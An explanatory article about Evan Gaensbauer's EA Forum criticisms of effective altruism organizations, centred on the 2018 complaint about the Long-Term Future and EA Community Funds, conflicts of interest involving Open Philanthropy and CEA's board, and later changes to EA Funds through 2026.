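# Evan Gaensbauer's criticisms of effective altruism organizations and leadership

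## Who Evan Gaensbauer is and which organizations the posts criticize

Evan Gaensbauer is a long-time organizer in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find and act on the ways of helping others that do the most good. Since at least 2018, Gaensbauer has used the EA Forum, the movement's main public discussion site, to criticize how EA's central organizations handle donors' money, who sits on their boards, and how they respond to complaints.

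Gaensbauer's critical posts fall into three groups. The best-known piece, *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability* (2018), is a full-length complaint about two donor funds that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran. A second group of much shorter posts, from January 2023 to April 2025, deals with boards and dominant funders. The third group, which begins in July 2022, is about criticism itself and what happens to people in the movement who offer it. Gaensbauer also writes about many other topics. Posts since 2022 include questions about AI podcasts, attendance at local meetups, and how outside employers regard experience at EA organizations.

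### Gaensbauer's record and disclosures

Most of the public record of Gaensbauer's ties to these organizations comes from Gaensbauer. On 16 January 2023, Gaensbauer published a statement of interests in *Evan_Gaensbauer's Quick takes* (2022), a running page of short posts. It describes about a decade of organizing EA groups, locally and online, and two paid connections, both from 2018. One was an EA Grant from a since-discontinued CEA programme meant to fund individuals and small new projects. The other was a part-time research contract of a couple of months with the Foundational Research Institute, which studied how to prevent very large-scale suffering in the future. Its successor, the Center on Long-Term Risk, has been a separate UK charity since the end of 2021.

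In the rest of the statement, Gaensbauer wrote that any formal conflict of interest had ended almost five years earlier, and denied ever signing a non-disclosure agreement with an EA organization or actively wanting a career in most parts of the movement. Gaensbauer added in a note the next day that some of this could change, though probably not within a year.

A critic has reason to publish such a statement because effective altruism is a small professional world in which a few funders support many of the jobs. Someone who reads an attack on one of those funders may reasonably wonder whether the writer hopes for its money, or has asked for money and been refused. A non-disclosure agreement can also leave a criticism incomplete in ways readers can't detect. The timing mattered too. The movement had lost one of its largest funders in a scandal two months earlier, and Gaensbauer posted the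 statement and three pointed quick takes in under two hours, while promising more posts that would touch on CEA.

In the statement, Gaensbauer claims "zero conflicts of interest", but also mentions many personal friends who work at EA organizations or with their support, and allows that these might count as informal conflicts. More important for the best-known complaint, the statement describes the position in 2023, while the complaint, the grant and the contract all date from 2018. Gaensbauer gives neither the month nor the amount of the grant. A grant from CEA is not an obvious motive for attacking CEA, but someone who had sought small-project money from CEA had a personal stake in how freely CEA gave it out, which is part of what the 2018 complaint is about. However, an email quoted in the 2018 post shows that Gaensbauer had no money of their own in the funds.

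Gaensbauer has since stopped organizing groups. In a later forum comment, Gaensbauer attributed this to a lack of confidence in helping the movement grow further, but still identified as an effective altruist. The criticism comes from a longtime participant who knows the organizations mainly as a volunteer, a grantee and a reader of their public documents, and who does not claim inside knowledge of their decisions.

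### The organizations

CEA runs the EA Forum, where Gaensbauer posted complaints about CEA. It also runs the EA Global conferences, supports local groups and gives grants to some of their organizers. In 2018 it ran EA Funds and EA Grants as well.

Until 2022, the name referred to both the organization just described and the legal charity above it. The charity also housed projects such as 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income. The board renamed the charity to end the confusion, according to Effective Ventures' *CEA Ops is now EV Ops*. Effective Ventures is the shared name of two charities, one in England and one in the United States, that work closely together.

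In December 2022, a researcher at Giving What We Can described the arrangement in a reply to *Bad Omens in current EA Governance* (2022), a critical post by a forum user who signed as Ludwig. Giving What We Can raised its own money, hired its own staff and set its own strategy, while the umbrella charity supplied finance, legal and personnel services and a board of trustees. The projects could therefore work quite separately day to day, but one board remained legally responsible for all of them.

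In 2018, Open Philanthropy was the largest grantmaker associated with effective altruism. It investigated and recommended grants, and most of the money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It is now called Coefficient Giving; *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) links to the announcement of the change. CEA was one of its large grantees and had received over $34.7 million from it by August 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Effective Altruism* page.

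EA Funds, which CEA launched in February 2017, serves people who want to give but lack the time or knowledge to choose among charities. A donor picks a cause, pays into a pooled fund, and has to trust the fund's manager to decide which organizations or people get the money. Three managers ran the four original funds. The Long-Term Future Fund aimed to reduce global catastrophic risks, especially from advanced AI, and the EA Community Fund aimed to build the movement.

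| Fund in 2018 | Manager in 2018 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Global Health and Development | Elie Hassenfeld | Continues |
| Animal Welfare | Lewis Bollard | Continues |
| Long-Term Future | Nick Beckstead | Closing; the new Transformative AI Fund covers much of the same ground |
| EA Community | Nick Beckstead | Continues as the EA Infrastructure Fund |

In the 2018 post, Gaensbauer calls all three managers program officers at Open Philanthropy. That fits Beckstead and Bollard better than Hassenfeld, who was best known as a co-founder of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Open Philanthropy grew out of. The general point still holds, because CEA had handed its donors' money to people whose main work was giving away, or advising on, much larger sums elsewhere.

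Beckstead's roles show how closely money and staff linked these organizations in 2018. He worked on global catastrophic risks at Open Philanthropy and led its new grantmaking in effective altruism. He also managed two of CEA's four funds, in the same two fields. He sat on CEA's three-person board for most of 2016 to 2020, according to a later quick take by Gaensbauer, who corrected it after hearing from a CEA staff member. CEA disclosed the overlap with Open Philanthropy on the funds' web pages as a possible reason not to donate, since Open Philanthropy might already be funding the best opportunities.

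### The FTX collapse and the names today

Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, failed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. FTX had quickly become a major funder of effective altruism, and its grantmaking arm, the Future Fund, had given CEA nearly $14 million by August 2022. Decrypt's *FTX Foundation Shutters Effective Altruism Fund as Key Execs Resign* reports that the fund wound down and its leading staff resigned as the exchange failed.

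Effective Ventures reached a settlement with the FTX estate and planned to turn the projects under its umbrella into independent organizations, according to its *EV updates*. The trustees decided to make the projects independent in November 2023, according to the *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025). 80,000 Hours left in March 2025, and several smaller projects left around the same time. The trustees expect to wind down the English charity in 2026 or later, once every project has left.

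CEA has been the last to leave Effective Ventures. It ran EA Funds until 2020, when the two became separate projects under that umbrella. In April 2025, *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (calebp, Robinson and Howie, 2025) announced that they would reunite, which they did on 1 July, still inside Effective Ventures. In early 2026, CEA's management wrote in *Building sustainable momentum* that the spin-out had taken longer than planned and that they now aimed for early to mid-2026. On an undated donation page, *Effective Ventures Foundation USA Inc*, the American charity describes the move as under way and directs CEA's supporters to a separate page for the new organization. Neither document gives a date on which CEA became legally independent.

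The Long-Term Future Fund closed as part of the reorganization. Its managers decided in 2026 to step back, partly because other funders had entered the field and partly because they saw more valuable uses for their time. They argued in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the fund's reputation rested on the judgement of particular people and that a new team should earn its own reputation under another name. The replacement launched in August 2026 and is now one of the four funds, according to the EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* page.

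The main source of money changed much less than the organizations' names. Open Philanthropy helped pay for CEA's independence from Effective Ventures with a $460,000 grant to the English charity and a simultaneous grant to the American one (*Centre for Effective Altruism spinout costs*, 2024). In their report for the year to June 2025, Effective Ventures' trustees still listed the charity's dependence on Open Philanthropy for most of its funding as a key risk. The merged CEA also expected Open Philanthropy to keep supporting the operating costs of EA Funds, though not the funds' grants.

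### How posts and votes work on the EA Forum

A full post on the EA Forum has its own title and page and can reach the front page. A quick take, formerly called a shortform post, is technically a comment on one user's standing page. Quick takes are easier to write than full posts, but readers are more likely to miss them. On 80,000 Hours' quick takes page, for example, only the owner can start a thread, according to a notice there, and the comments also appear in the forum's general listings.

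Gaensbauer deliberately wrote quick takes instead of full posts. When a reader asked in January 2023 why such long pieces were not full posts, Gaensbauer replied that they were thoughts for at least some people to notice, and that a full post would provoke more feedback and controversy than Gaensbauer could take on just then. Gaensbauer also said that there wasn't time to add links and details, and that the page was a usual place to draft fragments of later posts. The quick takes therefore offer less evidence than the 2018 complaint, as Gaensbauer intended.

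Readers can vote a post or comment up or down, and the net result is its score, or karma. A user's karma comes from other people's votes on everything the user has written. Gaensbauer had 2,386 karma on a profile with 866 comments, a total that reflects years of participation at least as much as approval.

Users with more karma can move a score more with each vote, and anyone can cast a "strong" vote that counts for more than an ordinary one. A score of +5 might therefore come from five newcomers, one veteran, or a larger group whose upvotes and downvotes mostly cancelled out. The software automatically adds the author's own upvote, so a score of one or two may not reflect any other reader's vote. Comments, including quick takes, have a separate agreement score that does not affect karma.

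The forum's vote weighting favours established users, some of whom work for the organizations that Gaensbauer criticizes. The forum does not show who voted which way, so we can't infer that insiders voted any particular post down. But the scores are a poor measure of what the wider membership thinks, and comparing them between formats is even less reliable. The 2018 complaint stands at +73 and the statement of interests at +9, but much of that gap may come from how many people saw each one.

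## The 2018 complaint about two donor funds

Others had asked before Gaensbauer why EA Funds gave out so little money. Ben West raised the question in the movement's Facebook group in September 2017, and Henry Stanley wrote forum posts about it in January and April 2018. Stanley's April post listed four worries. Delay made donations less valuable, because EA organizations had said that they valued a donation a year away 12% less than the same donation now. The funds held donations as cash, which earned no interest. They had no grant schedule, so donors couldn't sensibly choose between a fund and giving directly to a charity. Stanley's last and weaker objection was that the longer a fund held the money, the more likely its manager and donors were to end up wanting different things.

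By the summer, two of the four funds had made large grants. On 23 July 2018, Gaensbauer posted a complaint about the two funds that Nick Beckstead managed, the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Community Fund. Gaensbauer argued that these funds had been neglected and that Beckstead's plans for them did not match what CEA had told donors.

### Idle money and missed updates

In April 2018, Gaensbauer emailed CEA to ask whether either fund had made any new grants. JP Addison of CEA replied that neither had since January, and that CEA expected to announce more grants, updates and transparency before July. That month, Marek Duda, who was responsible for EA Funds at CEA, also told Stanley on the forum that a detailed post would follow within a couple of weeks. Neither the announcement nor the post had appeared when Gaensbauer wrote the complaint three months later.

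CEA has since conceded this charge in *Mistakes we've made*, a public list last updated in January 2024, where it admits missing the April promise. It published nothing more until August 2018, after what it describes as an additional post by a concerned community member.

Each fund had made one grant since its launch in February 2017. The Long-Term Future Fund gave about $14,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), and the EA Community Fund gave about $83,000 to EA Sweden. The unspent balances are less clear. Gaensbauer put them at over $1 million and almost $600,000 "as of April 2018", but also gave much smaller balances of $348,167 and $206,271, likewise dated to April.

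The smaller pair of figures probably comes from Stanley's January post about unspent money. The larger pair seems to date from the end of March, since a commenter later compared the payouts with the balances CEA had reported for that date. If so, the near-tripling that Gaensbauer described as happening over the last several months had ended by the start of April. The larger figures were also somewhat too high. CEA explained in the thread that its March numbers had included money it had not yet received, some of it large "testing" donations that several people had entered but never paid.

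None of this refutes the charge that the funds left money idle, but it suggests that the loss was smaller. If the two smaller balances sat idle for an extra six months, the cost at Stanley's 12% rate would be about $33,000.

Gaensbauer used the other two funds to show that faster grantmaking was possible. Elie Hassenfeld had paid $1.5 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative in April, and Lewis Bollard had paid $750,000 to animal charities over March and April. Both had also answered questions on the forum. Bollard is the fairer comparison because he, unlike Hassenfeld, made his grants while holding the same kind of job at Open Philanthropy as Beckstead. But a commenter pointed out within an hour that the grants Bollard had announced on Facebook in June were still missing from his fund's page. That delay suggests a problem with CEA's upkeep of the site, regardless of who managed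 the fund.

Beckstead replied to Gaensbauer later the same day. He had recently recommended grants that would use up all the money in both funds, and a rush of cryptocurrency donations had made the grants more urgent. He had made few grants before then because Open Philanthropy could make most of the ones he wanted, and with more money. He did not plan to make grants more often, but he agreed that a manager with more time would probably be better and said this was under consideration.

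That reply concedes the neglect and explains it. It also exposes a weak point in the complaint. Gaensbauer wrote that the funds had no schedule and that donors' money might sit for almost two years, until 2019. Yet in the update that Gaensbauer quoted at length, Beckstead said he planned to recommend grants using all the available money by 1 July 2018, and then make grants about once a year. He was unsure only about the timing of the 2019 round. But he had also said he would announce the 2018 grants later, so three weeks after the deadline donors still couldn't tell whether he had met it.

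### What donors thought they were giving to

The second charge depended on a few words in CEA's warnings to donors, which Gaensbauer read as a description of what the funds were for. On the Long-Term Future Fund's page, under a heading about reasons not to donate, CEA warned people who preferred established organizations that the manager had a record of funding newer ones and that "this trend is likely to continue". It gave donors to the EA Community Fund nearly the same warning.

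In his April update, however, Beckstead said he expected mainly to support organizations he knew and had funded before. He was not reviewing unsolicited proposals for small new projects, because he lacked the time to vet them and thought careless funding could do harm. He reasoned that a weak project might represent important ideas badly, or linger after failing and keep a better one from starting. He directed these applicants to EA Grants, but when Gaensbauer checked, that programme was not taking applications and CEA gave no date for the next round.

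Beckstead answered this charge on 2 August. He wrote that when the funds began, he had been unsure how to balance new and established organizations. Since then EA Grants had started, and he had found fewer new organizations he wanted to fund than he had expected. He quoted the fund's main description, which contained no promise to focus on new organizations, and thought the natural reading was that donors were giving him money to pass on at his discretion. But he regretted the warning, and told Gaensbauer that "likely" was too strong and "may" would have been better.

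On the text alone, Beckstead's case is stronger, because warning cautious donors doesn't promise anything to adventurous ones, and the only two grantees up to that point had both been new organizations. But CEA's later account favours Gaensbauer. CEA wrote that limited capacity had kept some funds from considering small, new projects, "originally one of the functions we hoped EA Funds would provide". Beckstead was sending small projects to EA Grants, which wasn't open. CEA admitted announcing dates for EA Grants rounds several times in 2018 and then not opening them, which misled people about whether the movement needed other sources of money.

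### The call to stop donating

Gaensbauer ended with four recommendations:

- Beckstead or CEA's executives should post a new plan for the two funds on the forum.
- CEA should consider hiring more managers for each fund.
- Past and current donors should tell CEA what kinds of projects they wanted to support.
- Until at least one of these things happened, people should stop giving to the two funds.

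At least one donor wrote, on 29 July, that they were cancelling their monthly donation to the Long-Term Future Fund. They had been giving for over a year so that they wouldn't have to research charities. The episode had also lowered their confidence in EA organizations generally, and they might invest the money instead. Gaensbauer accepted the choice to wait but discouraged the donor from generalizing, calling the lapse unusual for an EA organization.

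Another donor, who had once worked for CEA, was still glad to leave the decision to Beckstead. This donor wrote that Beckstead's full-time job was working out which organizations would do the most good over the long run, and that he had shown excellent judgement. Both donors had wanted to let an expert choose, so the wording about new organizations may have mattered less to them than whether the expert was paying attention.

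A third commenter upvoted the post but worried that many readers would take away little more than "Nick Beckstead = bad". They therefore added an "Ode to Nick Beckstead", which credited him with directing a lot of money to AI safety. The commenter later disclosed that they worked for an organization that CEA had just offered a grant.

### The July payouts

At the end of July, CEA published payouts of $917,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund and $526,000 from the EA Community Fund. The money went to five organizations that most donors already knew: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (which works on AI safety), the Center for Applied Rationality, 80,000 Hours, Founders Pledge and CEA itself. Beckstead gave nearly the same short rationale for both funds. He suggested that the grantees use the money to save staff time or make staff more productive, for example by subsidizing childcare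 or better electronics. He had not considered universities, because he thought their rules made such spending difficult.

Commenters reacted badly to this. An anonymous critic, whose comment someone else posted, wondered whether the rationale was "a joke or a calculated insult to the EA community". The critic thought that one paragraph and four bullet points, for more than $1 million, looked like three minutes' work. Another commenter accepted Beckstead's integrity but thought that good governance required much more explanation, especially when one recipient was so close to the grantmaker. This commenter added that anyone too busy to evaluate new projects should not be running the fund.

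A philosopher of science objected to the exclusion of universities, saying that research grants often pay for someone else to take over an academic's teaching, which saves time in the way Beckstead wanted. The head of operations at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute replied that Oxford could not pay directly for employees' childcare or raise their salaries to cover it. Both points may well be right, and a second paragraph of explanation from Beckstead would probably have settled the matter.

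Gaensbauer partly defended the grants, arguing that people at small nonprofits had passed up better careers elsewhere and that it was unfair to be outraged that they were not ascetics. Whether better pay and benefits did more good than seed money for new projects was a separate question, and Gaensbauer knew of several organizations that were looking to expand. Gaensbauer also found it odd that CEA and 80,000 Hours had each received money from both funds, since this blurred what each fund was for.

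By 4 August, Gaensbauer had concluded that donors would probably have chosen much the same charities themselves, so the funds had done more to delay the money than to waste it. Many commenters judged the grants more harshly. Gaensbauer's conclusion is still a harsh criticism of the idea of the funds, because donors had paid in so that an expert could find charities they would have missed.

### From Beckstead to CEA

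The original complaint blamed both Beckstead and CEA. Gaensbauer had written that Beckstead on his own lacked the capacity for even one of the funds, and that it was unacceptable for either him or CEA to answer a concern about transparency by promising none. After Beckstead's second reply, Gaensbauer apologized for the accusations of bad faith Beckstead had faced in the thread and no longer held him personally responsible for the mismatch. He now blamed CEA, saying that it had not given its staff the time to keep the funds' pages and donors up to date and that its leadership was out of touch with the movement.

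There is good support for shifting some of the blame from Beckstead to CEA. Early in 2018, CEA decided to put staff on other projects instead of EA Funds, only weeks after telling the community about substantial improvements planned for that year. But Gaensbauer blamed Beckstead less than Beckstead blamed himself. Beckstead, who was also a CEA trustee, had called the wording an error that he failed to catch, and the pace and the two-fund rationale were his own decisions.

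Gaensbauer expected to write a full follow-up post on how CEA and the movement could prevent a repeat. No later comment in the thread links to one, and it is unclear whether he published it.

### What changed

In October 2018, CEA announced new management teams for most of the funds and moved three of them to three rounds of grants a year. Beckstead stepped down from both of the funds he managed. He said the role was never meant to take much extra time, and that it would suit people who couldn't make most of their grants by other means. This was close to Gaensbauer's argument, and it met the second recommendation in substance.

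Gaensbauer's post most likely sped up a change that was already under discussion. It did not cause the payouts, which Beckstead had recommended before it appeared. CEA was also already considering another manager, and Stanley had been pressing for changes since January. The best evidence that the post had an effect is a comment left under it in December 2021 by Kerry Vaughan, who ran EA Funds at its launch and still worked for CEA in July 2018. Vaughan wrote that the problem "would have taken much longer to address otherwise", and called the post a fair and reasonable way to hold powerful people accountable. Vaughan was well placed to know, but was writing three years later and gave no details of what had happened inside CEA.

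CEA's list of mistakes supports more of the complaint than Beckstead's replies did. CEA accepts that the funds paid out slowly, partly because one person managed two funds. It also accepts that it presented EA Funds too favourably in 2017 and 2018 and played down criticism. CEA links to an outside review of its community-building work, which it calls thorough. The review, from September 2022, was entered in a contest for criticism of effective altruism. The reviewer, who worked mostly from public documents, thought the list understated CEA's mistakes so badly that CEA should overhaul it or take it down.

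The reviewer quoted Gaensbauer's complaint about EA Funds and agreed that the October changes, made within months of it, seemed to have fixed the slow grants. Gaensbauer had also complained about transparency, which had no clear remedy in that time. CEA says its failure to send donors regular updates lasted from 2016 to 2019, but the reviewer, a donor to the funds, was still getting only sporadic emails in 2022. By then EA Funds had raised roughly $50 million and had never published an assessment of how its grants turned out. The reviewer had set out to look for problems, but also credited CEA's management since 2019 with significant progress.

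### Optional reports

For a time, the new teams published detailed reports on their grants, but these became less frequent. In April 2022, one manager blamed the delays on a shortage of grantmakers as the number of grants grew. EA Funds had also begun to let grantees opt out of public reports, a change it announced in *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*.

The reason was that several people had said they weren't applying because of the reports. An applicant might worry about future job prospects, or want money for mental health support without everyone knowing. According to the announcement, the Long-Term Future Fund should be a good default source of money for individuals and new organizations, and funding more of them was worth the loss of transparency. One donor proposed, as a compromise, that the funds report how much went to each kind of private grant without naming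 anyone. The announcement's author liked the idea but made no commitment.

Caleb Parikh, who became interim head of EA Funds in June 2022, answered donors more bluntly in the comments on *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*. He said EA Funds passed private grants to private funders so that ordinary donors did not pay for projects they couldn't see. He also said that EA Funds was mostly for people happy to rely on its managers' judgement, and that because it tried hard to serve grantees, it might serve donors less well. A commenter replied that Giving What We Can was recommending these funds to "most people", who could not possibly judge the managers. Another had come to the post from an Animal Welfare Fund report that included a large undisclosed grant, which seems inconsistent with Parikh's assurance about private grants. After the FTX collapse, commenters asked again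 why donors should trust a fund that didn't show where its money went.

This repeated the 2018 dispute. The managers thought they were offering their own discretion, but the public description led donors to expect something else. A departing chair of the Long-Term Future Fund similarly admitted in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the wider community had "fairly little insight into the fund's current operations".

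### The fund's closure

EA Funds announced the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund on 11 August 2026. The fund had made one grant by July 2018. By the time of the announcement, it had made more than 820, worth just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (Lundin, 2026). The average grant was about $43,000, so the fund had long since become the source of small grants that Gaensbauer wanted.

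Parikh gave a legal reason for stopping, in addition to the arrival of other funders and the managers' competing work. Some of the most exciting grants went to individuals or companies, or to work close to policy, and these took a lot of time and carried legal or reputational risk for CEA. Parikh had begun to choose grants with CEA's limits in mind and no longer wanted to, though the trade-off seemed reasonable for CEA. Parikh also defended part-time grantmaking. The fund had relied on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it paid for. EA Funds' theory was that full-time grantmakers struggle to develop deep knowledge of a field.

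The successor, by contrast, has a full-time team. It has also promised to be "transparent by default", with quarterly reports that include private grants in the totals without listing them, much as the donor had suggested under the earlier announcement. Lundin promised the first report before the end of 2026 and asked readers to judge the fund by its reports.

The old fund had about $3.7 million left, of which about $0.9 million was to go to the new fund as a seed grant. The old managers kept control of the other $2.8 million, for existing applicants and similar projects. They planned to distribute most of it through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a platform on which several funders share the cost of grants. One of those managers, Oliver Habryka, had recently started the platform, and it waived its 5% fees to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter on the EA Funds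 announcement welcomed this but thought the bigger problem was that, in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. By November 2026, Lightcone Commons had decided its first round of grants.

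## Who controls the money and the boards

Within five hours of Gaensbauer's 2018 complaint, a commenter objected that Nick Beckstead was choosing grants in the same two fields for both EA Funds and Open Philanthropy, which had far more money. Faster payouts would not have solved this problem. The commenter cited two grants that Beckstead had investigated for Open Philanthropy since EA Funds began. Open Philanthropy recommended about $2.7 million for CEA. It also recommended $3.75 million over three years for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017).

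### How a gift might change nothing

Suppose Beckstead thinks MIRI should get $1.25 million in a given year, and Open Philanthropy is willing to pay all of it. A donor then gives $1,000 to the Long-Term Future Fund, and Beckstead passes it on to MIRI. MIRI now needs $1,000 less from Open Philanthropy, so he recommends an Open Philanthropy grant of $1,249,000 instead. MIRI ends up with the same amount either way, and Good Ventures keeps $1,000 that it would otherwise have spent.

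The gift's effect then depends on what Good Ventures does with the money. The commenter thought the effect might be zero, because Open Philanthropy was already spending less than its budget. If it lacked good grants to make, or staff to find them, extra money wouldn't help, and the funds would have put donors' money "on the wrong side of a bottleneck".

CEA had considered this objection when it launched the funds in 2017 and thought it less serious. Open Philanthropy would presumably spend the extra $1,000 eventually, on the least promising grant it was still willing to make. At the time, it very tentatively guessed that even this "last dollar" did more good than a gift to GiveWell's top charities. That answer is reasonable for donors who trust Open Philanthropy completely, but it gives them little reason to want a separate fund. As another commenter said in 2018, nobody was calling for Open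 Philanthropy to take money from small donors.

Making grants for both Open Philanthropy and an EA fund doesn't by itself show that gifts to the fund change nothing, because Lewis Bollard also did both. A gift changes nothing only if the fund's manager could have got Open Philanthropy to pay for the same grant. One commenter guessed that Beckstead could usually do this, while Bollard often had further animal welfare grants he wanted to make.

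There are two reasons to think the July 2018 payouts did add something. Open Philanthropy usually prefers to supply no more than half of an organization's funding, and it aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, according to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017). MIRI had to find the rest elsewhere, so a gift from the fund need not have reduced what Open Philanthropy gave. Beckstead also wrote, in a statement CEA published in August 2018, that he had mainly wanted to make his grants in these fields larger at Open Philanthropy but couldn't, and that this was a large part of why he chose the July grants.

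MIRI received $488,994 from the Long-Term Future Fund, equal to about 39% of what Open Philanthropy gave it in a year, and this was therefore probably extra money. But Beckstead wrote in EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018) that the recipients were much less short of money than before. The limit of one half was also partly meant to keep grantees independent, and it does this less well when the same person controls some of the other half. A commenter had pointed out at the launch that if Open Philanthropy lost faith in a charity, the fund would presumably drop it too.

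The question came up again in 2021 about the Global Health and Development Fund. Someone replying on the fund's behalf under *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* agreed that its money was interchangeable with other donors' money, and said that if the fund couldn't afford a strong opportunity, its managers would expect to ask Open Philanthropy or someone else to pay.

### Beckstead's seat on CEA's board

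Beckstead was also a trustee of CEA, which received $218,598 from his two funds in July 2018. He had also investigated Open Philanthropy's grant to CEA, and CEA's *Open Philanthropy Project grant renewal* disclosed this overlap. Under the rules CEA set when it launched EA Funds, fund managers' recommendations needed its trustees' approval, so Beckstead was recommending money for CEA to a board he sat on. A donor had asked in 2017 how he would recuse himself when CEA wanted money from the movement-building fund, but the July 2018 payout report doesn't mention any recusal.

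Gaensbauer was "not too concerned" about the trusteeship, because CEA had disclosed it from the start. He explicitly denied that it was a conflict of interest, because Beckstead sincerely believed in the grants. These reasons do not fully address the concern.

A conflict of interest comes from a person's position, so even an honest person can have one. Disclosing the conflict lets donors decide whether to accept it, but doesn't remove it.

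Gaensbauer did worry that CEA and 80,000 Hours were paid from both funds, receiving about $386,000 in all, or just over a quarter of the total. Gaensbauer thought this could lead organizations to advertise a concern for the long-term future to win movement-building money, while good projects without that emphasis went unnoticed. Beckstead explained in the payout report that 80,000 Hours could qualify under either fund, and that CEA would use its long-term money for a new project to expand academic research on global priorities.

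### More managers for each fund

Before the complaint, Gaensbauer had suggested adding more managers in a comment on Henry Stanley's first post about the funds. Gaensbauer wrote that Open Philanthropy's staff were the best initial choice, but that someone else should share the work because their main jobs mattered more than the funds. Gaensbauer saw a greater need for outside oversight if CEA didn't make such changes.

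CEA once had a similar goal. At the launch, it said that if the funds continued after a three-month trial, it would aim for no more than half of the managers to be Open Philanthropy staff. Seventeen months later, the original three managers were still running all four funds.

A commenter on the 2018 complaint proposed several funds in each field, each with its own manager, so that donors could choose between them and managers would have more reason to spend promptly and explain themselves. The commenter also listed possible drawbacks: friction between managers, too little money in each fund for large grants, and a greater chance that someone would fund a harmful project.

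Gaensbauer thought the benefits clearly outweighed these costs. Rules could limit the friction, and having one manager run two funds had already caused plenty of it. Managers might well agree on the best large grants, and only the Global Health and Development Fund seemed to have made grants above $500,000. Gaensbauer found the worry about harmful projects strange, since nobody had argued that one manager's judgement was faultless.

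That last reply doesn't address the difficulty. If any one of five managers can fund a project alone, it needs the support of only the most optimistic one. Bad projects will therefore be funded more often than if the managers had to decide together, even if all five are good judges.

The donor who had once worked for CEA made the best case for keeping Beckstead, which was that Beckstead had worked in the field for nearly ten years and had well-informed colleagues to test his views with. But those colleagues were at Open Philanthropy, so the connection that made his funds partly redundant also gave him some of the expertise donors wanted.

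Much of this debate concerned a job that Beckstead had already agreed to leave. He told CEA around April that he was interested in stepping down, and the search for successors began in late May, according to CEA's August update. His reply to Gaensbauer on 23 July didn't mention that he wanted to leave, which donors deciding whether to keep giving would have wanted to know.

In August, CEA also said it had become more worried about drawing every manager from Open Philanthropy and GiveWell. It suggested "junior" funds run by less tested grantmakers, which would survive only if they attracted enough donations. It chose teams to run the main funds. In *Announcing new EA Funds management teams*, CEA listed wider networks and a greater range of views among its reasons, and named disagreement and poor group dynamics as plausibly the largest risk. Elie Hassenfeld continued to run the global health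 fund alone, as a rough control group. When a commenter complained that the community had foreseen these problems long before, CEA acknowledged that feedback had largely inspired the changes.

The new teams still had close ties to the old arrangement. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser to both his former funds, and Matt Wage joined both teams. The new chair of the Long-Term Future Fund, Matt Fallshaw, spent part of his time at MIRI, which had received more than half of the fund's July payout.

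### CEA as police, Open Philanthropy as government

In August 2018, Gaensbauer described CEA as "a representative agency of the EA movement" that was failing in that role. In a quick take in January 2023, two months after FTX collapsed, he responded to a long-standing complaint that CEA denied being the government of effective altruism while acting like one. He wrote that CEA was "more like the police force", and that Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy had been the "de facto government" from perhaps 2014 to 2020. He added that FTX's rise had changed that, and that its fall had left the movement with no government.

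The distinction has some merit, since CEA can decide who takes part in the forum and the main conferences, while Open Philanthropy has more influence over which work people can be paid to do. But Gaensbauer gives no example of CEA policing anyone, and Open Philanthropy has no power over people who don't need its money.

In 2026, a former CEA employee who managed its grants to local groups from 2018 to 2021 gave a more useful account of this kind of influence. The employee had judged groups mainly by whether members went on to potentially high-impact jobs. Group organizers often gave career advice, so their funding could depend on what the people they advised decided to do. This could influence the advice without CEA ordering anyone to recommend particular careers. The former employee now thinks judging groups this way was a mistake, but finds it hard to tell how much it affected the advice.

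The claim that the government vanished with FTX is harder to defend. By August 2022, Open Philanthropy had given CEA about two and a half times as much in total as FTX's Future Fund had. When FTX failed, Open Philanthropy lost its main rival as a funder. If Open Philanthropy's money had made it a government before 2020, the same reasoning would make it one again in 2023.

### Small boards and busy trustees

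In another quick take from January 2023, Gaensbauer discussed CEA's board from 2016 to 2020, a period that CEA identifies in its list of mistakes as its longest run of problems. Gaensbauer first named Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, as one of the three members for most of that time, then corrected this to the philosopher Toby Ord. The other two were Beckstead and William MacAskill, a co-founder of CEA.

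The correction matters because it leaves Beckstead as the only one of CEA's three directors who came from its largest funder. There would have been two if Karnofsky had been on the board instead of Ord. The corrected post still shows that a very small group was responsible for CEA during its worst period, and that one member of the group managed two of the funds CEA was neglecting. But Gaensbauer doesn't identify a decision that a larger or more independent board would have made differently.

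Gaensbauer also quoted Karnofsky's statement from June 2022 that he sat on four boards besides Open Philanthropy's, and called this too many for one person in effective altruism. In the post, Gaensbauer didn't name the boards or say whether Open Philanthropy funded those organizations. If it did, Karnofsky's seats would have given it influence inside its own grantees, which is a more serious concern than how busy he was.

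Effective Ventures tried to widen its boards after FTX failed by holding an open call for trustees. In 2023, one of its trustees said the English charity had added one new member, who hadn't come through the open call. Other candidates were waiting while the boards, which were short of time, settled strategic questions.

### Whose money it is

Good Ventures' money belongs to Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. On one view, they don't owe members of a movement a vote on how to spend it, even if it funds the work of many of those members. Comparing Good Ventures to a government is badly mistaken on this view, because governments take money from citizens and Good Ventures gives it away. Demands for control might also drive donors off, and forum users wouldn't necessarily choose better grants.

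This is a good answer to anyone who wants the community to direct Good Ventures' spending, but a much weaker answer to the 2018 complaint. Gaensbauer wrote at the time that EA Funds differed from other large funds because its money came from individual effective altruists. Those donors had legally given up ownership of their donations to CEA, which warned them at the launch that they would have to trust it. Their main remaining power was to stop giving, which Gaensbauer had recommended.

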